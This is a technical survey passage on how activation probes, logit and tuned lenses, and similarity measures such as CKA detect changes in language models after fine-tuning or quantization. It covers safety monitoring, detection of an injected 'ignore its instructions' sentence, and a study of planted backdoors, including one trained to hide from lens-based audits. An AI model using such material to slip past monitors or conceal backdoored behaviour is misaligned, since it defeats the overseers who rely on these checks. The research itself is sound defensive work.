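AUC also doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, since it depends only on how the examples rank, but such a shift can greatly change how many prompts a fixed threshold flags. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would make it flag about 15%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how fixed thresholds behave across 16 public model updates. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Changes in the spread of the scores also contributed. Resetting the threshold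 using stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

Shifts and rotations can occur together. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), continually refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° during fine-tuning. Harmful examples also drifted across the frozen probe's boundary but stayed separable from harmless ones. A frozen profile can therefore fall when plotted as accuracy but not when plotted as AUC.

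This makes partial falls in probe accuracy hard to interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on code. Their probes predicted which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a given name. Over the training run, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% and the refitted probe's from 86.4% to 79.2%. According to Ravulapalli and Chadha, the gap between the two final accuracies shows that the old probe fits the later model less well, but it cannot be used to divide the fall into seven points from information that was lost and eight from information that moved.

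### Frozen probes after routine updates

Developers who use probes as safety monitors need to know which model updates break the probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes monitored four concepts: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations (using synthetic prompts), and XSTest's contrast between unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound alarming.

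The twelve updates were five forms of quantization, three LoRAs, the same three LoRAs merged into the weights, and one QLoRA. The LoRAs were trained for general instruction-following, refusal of unsafe requests, and removal of personal information. Duan probed six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, and 24) and fitted each probe on five different subsamples of the training prompts. That makes 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantized Gemma models were not publicly available, which left 2,520.

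Under the criteria the study set in advance, a "big drop" is a loss of at least 0.05 AUC, and a probe fails outright if its AUC ends below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit rounding (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
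| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging a LoRA made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the software applies it. NF4 quantization alone did little harm, but QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of an NF4 model, did the most. The evidence is weaker than the number of cells implies, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells in the main grid come from only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model. Duan also trained the safety LoRA from three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

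Quantization left the frozen profiles nearly flat at all six depths, LoRA lowered them at most layers, and QLoRA lowered them most in the middle layers. The big drops clustered in particular combinations of concept and layer. These combinations were 98% the same for runtime and merged LoRA, and about 74% the same for QLoRA and either form of LoRA.

The frequency of big drops varied even more by concept than by layer. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. Big drops were more common for concepts that were less readable before the updates, when the median AUCs were 0.848, 0.946, 0.983 and 0.993, respectively. The rotation formula predicts some of this pattern, since a 35° rotation would lower an AUC of 0.848 to 0.800 but one of 0.993 only to 0.977. The median losses Duan measured for those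 two concepts were 0.089 and 0.005, so readability probably explains only part of the difference. Duan also suggests that personal information may occupy directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning could displace more easily, and notes that two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles text containing personal information.

Most of the lost performance came from information that had moved. In 42 cells that Duan checked with refitted probes, the median probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC.

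### Realigning the activations without labels

A second repair needs no labelled examples. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map $A$ that carries each modified activation $h'$ back towards its counterpart in the reference model. The frozen probe then reads $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. For a linear map,

$$w \cdot (Ah') = (A^{\top}w) \cdot h'$$

so the frozen probe and the map together amount to a new linear probe on the modified model. If that combination works, the concept must still be linearly readable there.

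On a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair had to recover only half of the lost AUC or bring the score above 0.70. But probes for personal information, the worst-hit concept, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

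In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, probes fell close to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored them. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the drop, and the rest required stretching or shearing the activation space along about 16 to 64 dimensions. A researcher who tries only a rotation could therefore mistake moved information for lost information.

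### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos tested frozen probes after much heavier training and found almost no loss of AUC. Each of the four base models had two successors. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. In this form of distillation, the student starts from an existing network, so its layers still correspond to the reference model's. The other successor was the base model developer's own instruction-tuned chat model.

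The table gives AUCs on XSTest. The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, each of which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled: frozen, refitted, rotation | Chat: frozen, refitted, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881, 34.9° | 0.872, 0.899, 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930, 35.1° | 0.925, 0.948, 24.2° |
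| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923, 31.2° | 0.926, 0.951, 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958, 30.5° | 0.938, 0.948, 17.1° |

The largest loss was 0.011, and the refitted probe beat the base model's AUC in all eight cases. These results mostly match the fourth outcome, in which the frozen probe holds and the refitted one rises. Tsatsos does not claim to have shown that the AUCs are equal. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model, the confidence interval includes losses as large as 0.045, close to what Duan counts as a big drop. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

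The frozen threshold was less reliable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to refitted ones, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicts. Real activations do not form round clouds, and Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use. The chat models did not show this excess consistently, and with only four model families, the pattern is tentative.

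The 35° rotation of the safety direction looks like an ordinary side effect of distillation rather than a change particular to safety. Tsatsos compared it with the rotation of 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every way of dividing XSTest's eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three marked whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions for all 35 group splits in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

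Alarming words alone probably don't explain why the probes still worked on XSTest, since the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, far below any of the probes. On OR-Bench, the Llama base model's probe had an AUC of 0.669, only slightly above the text-only classifier's 0.640, so that probe's result is weak evidence that the model kept its representation of harm.

### Why the two studies disagree

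It is odd that small LoRAs damaged so many probes while distillation on hundreds of thousands of examples damaged so few. The studies differ in at least four ways that could matter:

| Difference | Duan | Tsatsos | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Four concepts, with XSTest the most stable | XSTest, checked on OR-Bench | Partly, and not sufficient |
| Token position | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last eight tokens of raw text | Not directly |
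| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts | Yes, with a simpler classifier |
| Update | LoRA and QLoRA on chat models | Distillation and instruction tuning of base models | No |

The choice of concept does not seem to fully explain the difference, because XSTest probes can also degrade after fine-tuning. In Duan's experiments, XSTest had big drops in 8% of cells, so at most 12% of the fine-tuned cells had them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's setup on XSTest and got a different result. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples, and frozen probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUC on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.080 to 0.098 on the 3-billion-parameter one. Duan had used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the two XSTest results probably differ because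 of the fine-tuning data or settings.

Layer choice explains little. When Tsatsos checked every layer of every model, the largest loss was 0.030. That check used a classifier based on the difference between class averages, while the main probes used logistic regression, so it does not quite rule out layer effects for the main probes.

Token position remains a possible explanation. Duan compared probes in twelve cells and found a loss of 0.030 on the prompt and 0.082 on the model's response. The position a probe reads can evidently affect the result, but this comparison did not test a chat-formatted final token against an average over raw text.

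The type of update may matter most, and it is the least tested. Under the round-cloud formula, the losses Duan found for personal information would require rotations of about 56° to 59°, much larger than any Tsatsos measured. Duan did not measure angles, so the LoRAs may have rotated the activations that far or changed them in some other way. Applying the same probes and prompts to both sets of models would test this directly.

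### Probes that work on other models

Some researchers have tried to build probes that don't depend on a model's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of anchor examples, typically 300 or 600 of them. This is a relative representation. A probe trained on the angles is an anchored probe. If a modification applied the same rotation $R$ to every activation, the angle between an activation $h$ and an anchor $a$ would not change:

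$$\arccos\frac{Rh \cdot Ra}{\|Rh\|\,\|Ra\|} = \arccos\frac{h \cdot a}{\|h\|\,\|a\|}$$

The "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. In the XSTest experiment, global anchored probes lost only 0.001 to 0.012 AUC on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller one.

The equation does not seem to explain this success. It requires running the anchors through the modified model, but the reported probes used the anchors' original activations. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors, the global probes did no better overall and in several cases did worse. Single-layer anchored probes lost between 0.065 and 0.130 on the larger model, often more than standard probes did, so combining layers may matter more than using angles. Whatever the explanation, probes designed to keep working after a model is updated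 are poorly suited to detecting updates.

Anchored probes can also transfer between separately trained models, even ones with different widths and depths. Bakker and Louizos found that transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of their above-chance AUC, depending on the task, when the source model was chosen by its results on other models. Standard probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of coordinates, performed at chance on the same kinds of task. Anchored probes also clearly failed in some cases. For example, a transferred probe predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

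Rotating one model's activations to match another's can transfer probes better than anchoring. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 neutral sentences through pairs of unrelated models and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other. Across six models from four families, probes transferred this way kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC when detecting harmful requests and other properties of the input. When both methods used the same kind of logistic probe, the median AUC was 0.108 higher with rotation than with global anchored probes.

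More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well. Alpman and Altun attribute this to these maps shrinking directions that vary little in neutral text, some of which carry the concept. Dingeto, by contrast, found that a rotation was not flexible enough. Those experiments compared small models of one design, so the best map probably depends on the models and on the text used to fit it.

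Alpman and Altun's results also show that the angle between probes can be a poor predictor of performance. On one task, judging the difficulty of mathematical problems, transferred probes and the target models' own probes had a cosine of about 0.13, or an angle of more than 80°. If the activations formed round clouds, a transferred probe would have an AUC of about 0.54. The measured AUC was 0.776, against 0.787 for the models' own probes. The test set had only 108 problems, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.54 and 0.776. Two probes can point in very different directions overall and still agree along the few directions in which the activations vary most.

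Transfer was much worse for sycophancy, where the label records whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes fell from an AUC of 0.82 on their own model to 0.62 on another, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels differed. For a simpler probe based on class averages, these disagreements accounted for 31% of the fall across all 300 prompts and 98% on a narrower shared set. A frozen probe can score worse after fine-tuning for the same reason if it predicts behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request. Before concluding that the information moved, a researcher has to relabel the modified model's behaviour, because the old labels may no longer be correct.

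## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

A probe needs labelled examples, and the labels can go out of date when a modification changes the model's behaviour. The logit lens needs no labels, because it reads each layer with the model's own output matrix instead of a trained classifier. However, it shows only the token the model would predict if processing stopped at that layer.

A transformer normally makes its prediction only after the last layer. It rescales the final activation to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every token gets a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these steps to the activation $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

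$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The final state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. At the last layer there are no later additions, so the lens must reproduce the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used this as a check on every prompt.

### Prediction curves

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method on GPT-2, printing the top guess at each layer. To compare models, it helps to reduce each layer to a number. One choice is the probability of the final answer, meaning the token the whole model ranks first. Another is that token's rank in the vocabulary. A third is the KL divergence between the final distribution $p$ and the layer's distribution $q_\ell$, measured in bits and equal to zero only if the two agree on every token:

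$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

An answer's rank and probability can change differently across layers. The answer may rise from rank 20,000 to rank 5 by halfway through the network while its probability stays close to zero. Prediction depth, the layer after which the top guess stops changing, is analogous to a probe's onset layer.

In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the final answer was usually among the top candidates. One exception was a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. Since the model could copy the word, it must have kept some record of it that the lens did not pick up at the position where the model made the prediction.

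*Semantic Gravity Wells* plotted probability curves for a 28-layer model told not to use a certain word. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word's probability was near zero in every case. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but it kept rising when the model disobeyed. The paper suggests that the instruction takes effect, or fails to, in layers 22 to 27. The curves support that suggestion, but they only show when the difference reaches the output vocabulary. Earlier layers could already have determined whether the model would obey, in a form the lens can't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token ranked first at one layer may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

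### Lens and probe compared

A concept probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two classes, while the logit lens uses a fixed direction for each token. The lens isn't fitted to labels, so it can't memorise them, which *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts as an advantage over probes. But the lens only measures alignment with one projection, so it can miss a concept that is linearly readable.

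*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) studied models that process sound and images as well as text. In three of them, the logit lens showed almost no signal for the correct answer at any layer. Linear probes on the same models still detected whether an example was misleading, with 83% to 99% accuracy. The two tools had slightly different targets, so the comparison is not exact, but the layers clearly held relevant information even though the lens curve was flat.

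Probes can also read properties that the model is not about to mention. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue cylinder. They trained probes to recover the object's colour and size, which only some questions mentioned. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

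| What the probe could read | Colour (8 options) | Size (2 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 89% |
| Lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 81% |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% |

The middle row uses the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens explained below. Two lens scores per layer kept a good deal of information about the object, though less than the activations did. A person looking at the two curves would see only the model's prediction settling on yes or no.

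### Why the logit lens fails on some models

The logit lens works only if the middle layers store a prediction in the same coordinates as the last layer. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its activations at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. Each transformer layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it, which gives the model some tendency to keep the same coordinates but doesn't guarantee it.

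*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the coordinates drift by comparing different layers' covariance matrices, which record how the activations' coordinates vary together. Layers that were farther apart had less similar matrices, and the change was often sharp at the last layer, whose coordinates the lens assumes.

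A few very large coordinates can also distort the reading. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions that dominate the covariance of activations in later layers. Normalisation divides by the activation's size, so a huge coordinate shrinks all the others. If the last layers would normally remove that coordinate, the lens applies the output matrix to a state that the matrix was never trained on.

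The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's predictions over a large body of text and compared the average with that of the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the two averages typically differed by a factor of 16 to 32 in the probability of a token. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens undervalues a token at most layers, that token's curve will rise late on almost any prompt, whatever the model is doing.

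In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself at more than half the layers. Even for models where the lens works, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) advises against trusting its top predictions in early layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to translate each layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates before reading them. The tuned lens gives every layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, together called a translator:

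$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training freezes the model and adjusts only the translators, minimising the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output, so training needs no labelled data. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training.

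A small example shows how the two can give different results for the same activations. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the vocabulary consists of "Paris" and "Rome", and the output matrix uses the first coordinate as the score for Paris and the second as the score for Rome. The example omits normalisation. When the answer is Paris, layers 2 and 3 hold the evidence in the second coordinate, and layer 4 moves it to the first. Prompts with the answer Rome are equally common and follow the same pattern with the coordinates swapped.

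| Layer | Activation on a Paris prompt | Logit lens: probability of Paris | Tuned lens: probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 (final) | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At layer 2 the logit lens gives Paris a probability of $e^0/(e^0+e^2) = 0.12$. The tuned lens, trained on many prompts of both kinds, has a translator that swaps the coordinates and stretches them to their final size:

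$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The answer first appears at layer 4 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it gives 0.95 at both layers 2 and 3, even though the evidence is weaker at layer 2. Its curve therefore shows how well the final answer can be predicted from each layer, which is not quite the same as how much of the computation the model has completed by that layer.

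Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, think this makes the tuned lens "too good at its job". One of their prompts had the answer "red" and required the model to work out "Mars" first. The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers, but the tuned lens mostly skipped Mars and went straight to red. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the translator with a matrix that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations, averaged over many texts and over the current and later token positions:

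$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps most often and the tuned lens least often. The tuned lens still predicted the final output best at every depth, as its training would suggest. This seriously limits its use for comparing models, because if fine-tuning taught a model to recall "red" directly, without the intermediate step "Mars", the model's tuned-lens curve might hardly change.

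Researchers also disagree about early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether bias from the lens's training explained its early-layer results and concluded that those results reflected real information. The two papers studied different models, so both could be right. It would be sensible to check the offset on each model before interpreting the early part of the curve.

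The trained version is not always better. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the image tokens of four vision-language models, and the tuned lens did slightly better on one and worse on the other three.

### Flagging an unusual input

In a 2023 test, the tuned lens worked well for detecting unusual inputs to a single, unchanged model. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice, with and without an added sentence telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the lens to record the probability of every possible answer at every layer. They fitted standard outlier detectors to the probabilities from normal prompts only, then tested whether the detectors flagged the tampered prompts.

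The tuned lens had an AUC at or near 1.0 on five of the nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. However, a simpler detector, which measures how far an activation at one middle layer lies from the normal ones, did as well as the tuned lens or better on every task except one. On a task about the timing of events, it scored 1.00 and the tuned lens 0.74. The exception was a set of hard science questions, on which the tuned lens scored up to 0.81 and the simpler detector 0.57. All the attacks used the same sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks with varied wording.

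Later detectors have used related signals. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) scores prompts by how uncertain the intermediate predictions are, to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) builds a detector from Jacobian-lens readings. Although the lens itself needs no labels, the detector needs a classifier trained on 680 labelled pairs of prompts for each model.

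Some differences between inputs barely affect the curve. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) compared tuned-lens curves for right and wrong answers in five models. Both rose abruptly at about the same layers, and the correlation between answering wrongly and settling on an answer at a later layer ranged from −0.17 to 0.48 across models and datasets.

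### Flagging a changed model

An input detector compares one prompt with others while the model and the lens stay fixed. Detecting a changed model requires comparing two models on the same prompts and checking whether their curves differ by more than harmless training would explain. The 2023 detection experiment did not test this because it included no modified models.

In a separate test, Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general web text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, or roughly 1.2 bits per token, assuming about four bytes to a token. On a set of chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Belrose and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had barely affected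 the representations the lens uses, and proposed using the tuned lens to monitor such changes during fine-tuning.

I would read the result as weaker support for monitoring than it first appears.

The small penalty shows that the lens still works on a fine-tuned model. But low sensitivity is a drawback in a monitor, because turning a text predictor into a chat assistant changes its behaviour considerably. The test also covered only one pair of models and didn't include harmless and harmful versions to tell apart.

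Anyone who compares two models this way has to decide whether to retrain the translators. Suppose fine-tuning changes the Paris model so that layers 2 and 3 hold the evidence in the first coordinate, with activations (2, 0) and (3, 0). The last layer and the final answer stay the same. Three lenses then give three different accounts:

| Lens on the modified model | Probability of Paris at layers 2, 3 and 4 | Apparent change |
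|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens, retrained | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | None |
| Tuned lens, frozen | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | The answer arrives two layers later |
| Logit lens | 0.88, 0.95, 0.95 | The answer arrives two layers earlier |

The retrained lens hides the change because its new translators compensate for it. The frozen lens detects the change but makes it look like a delay, when the evidence has only moved to another coordinate. As with frozen and refitted probes, the two readings together are more informative than either alone. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also argues for keeping the measuring tool fixed, but it uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a small number of active features. The autoencoder is trained only on the original model, so a change in its readings can't come from the autoencoder adapting to the modified model.

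Retraining the lens also changes its target. If fine-tuning switches the model's answer from Paris to Rome, a retrained lens learns to predict Rome, and the curve for the final answer can keep its shape even though the answer has changed. Plotting the same token for both models avoids this.

The output matrix can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the numbers in the original Paris model's output matrix but leaves every layer unchanged. With the new matrix, the logit lens's probability for Paris falls from 0.12 to 0.02 at layer 2 and rises from 0.95 to 0.998 at layer 4, although no activation has changed. Reading both models through the reference model's matrix removes this false alarm. However, the last-layer reading may then differ from the modified model's real output, so a change in the matrix needs a separate check. The Vicuna test copied LLaMA's translators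 but used Vicuna's own output matrix, so it did not hold the whole instrument fixed.

No published study seems to have used a frozen tuned lens to monitor fine-tuning, but researchers have used other lenses to compare models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens on base and fine-tuned models. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study what post-training changes, and found that a post-trained model's reactions to a request, such as concern about safety, appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the user's message.

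In the closest follow-up, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on) in copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of their methods runs ordinary text without the trigger through the original and modified models, averages the difference in activations, and reads that difference as a list of tokens. The lens and output matrix always come from the original model, so neither can create a difference.

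One backdoor made the model bring up whales. The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for a version whose training penalised whale-related words on prompts without the trigger. The J++-lens is a less noisy variant of the Jacobian lens.

| Lens applied to the activation difference | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
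|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 616 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 368 |

A better lens made the ordinary backdoor much easier to detect, but an attacker who expected the test could push the words that reveal the backdoor far down the lens's ranked list of tokens. Reading the differences between the two models' weights through the same J++-lens was more robust, with a revealing word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. That score depends on knowing which word to look for, and a real auditor would not know this.

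Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. For the whale backdoor, no method ranked whale words high in the control. For a LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight-based readings ranked refusal words as high in the control as in the backdoored model. They correctly showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal but could not distinguish a backdoor from ordinary training on refusals.

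## Measuring how similar two models' layers are

Probes and lenses can only find changes in the concepts or tokens that a researcher chooses to look for. Similarity measures don't require that choice. The researcher runs the same texts through both models and gets a single score for how similar two layers' activations are. The score is evidence about whether the activations changed, but researchers often treat it as evidence about the information in them too. This can mislead them, because the score can stay near its maximum when a concept disappears, or drop sharply when every concept is still readable.

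### CKA and Procrustes distance

Suppose $n$ texts go through both models. Let $X$ hold the reference model's activations at one layer, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate, and let $Y$ hold the modified model's. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean.

Comparing $X$ and $Y$ number by number would be a mistake, because a harmless rotation changes every number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided this by comparing texts with one another inside each model. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of texts' activations. It records how the layer arranges the texts, and rotating the activations leaves it unchanged. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) treats $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which simplifies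 to

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the texts identically, apart from overall scale, and 0 when no coordinate of one layer correlates with any coordinate of the other.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible, as Alpman and Altun did to transfer probes, and measures what is left:

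$$d(X,Y)=\min_R\|XR-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

$R$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually divide $X$ and $Y$ by their norms first, so the distance lies between 0 and 2.

Rotating a layer's activations changes neither measure. Rescaling every activation by the same factor doesn't change CKA either, but it changes Procrustes distance unless that division is done first. Stretching the activations along some directions but not others can change both measures, even though a network could undo any invertible stretch in the next layer's weights. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by all such stretches is useless on small samples. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are texts, as when 4,096-coordinate layers are compared on 1,000 texts, the measure generally gives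 every pair of layers the same score.

CKA deliberately gives more weight to directions with higher variance. One reason is that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), so the size of a direction seems to be meaningful.

### Reading a layer-against-layer map

A researcher can compute CKA for every pairing of a reference layer with a modified layer and plot the scores as a grid. The diagonal compares each layer with its own counterpart. Here is an invented example with four layers:

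| | Modified 1 | Modified 2 | Modified 3 | Modified 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Reference 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reference 3 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Reference 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The columns show that modified layers 2, 3 and 4 most resemble reference layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the modified model seems to be running one layer late. Plotting only the diagonal (0.99, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91) would show just a slight change from layer 2 onwards.

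Mapping the reference model against itself helps show whether 0.92 is high or low. The diagonal of this map is exactly 1, and the cells beside it show how much one layer of ordinary processing changes the score. If reference layers 2 and 3 score 0.92 with each other, then a score of 0.92 between the reference and modified versions of layer 3 means that the modification changed the layer about as much as one layer of processing does. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and can score very close to 1, so even 0.98 may reflect a change as large as one layer of processing. Copies of the reference model with harmless fine-tuning provide a second baseline, as they do for probes.

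Similarity maps sometimes contain large blocks of layers that all score high with each other. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that traced such blocks in very large networks to a few dominant inputs. A block may therefore reflect those inputs more than the layers themselves.

### Where the scores and the probe disagree

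Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 100 and 1, and the modified model deletes the second. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times 100}=0.99995$$

Suppose that only the second coordinate encodes some concept. Positive examples average 0.9 on it and negative examples −0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 within each class. A probe on the reference model has an AUC of 0.998, but on the modified model even a refitted probe does no better than chance. CKA barely changes because its formula squares the variances, which gives the second coordinate only 1/10,001 of the weight.

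The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Suppose the modified model keeps both coordinates and adds a third, containing pure noise with a variance of 1,000:

$$\text{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{100^2+1^2}{100^2+1^2+1000^2}}=0.10$$

The layers now look almost unrelated, yet a frozen probe that gives the third coordinate a weight of zero works exactly as before.

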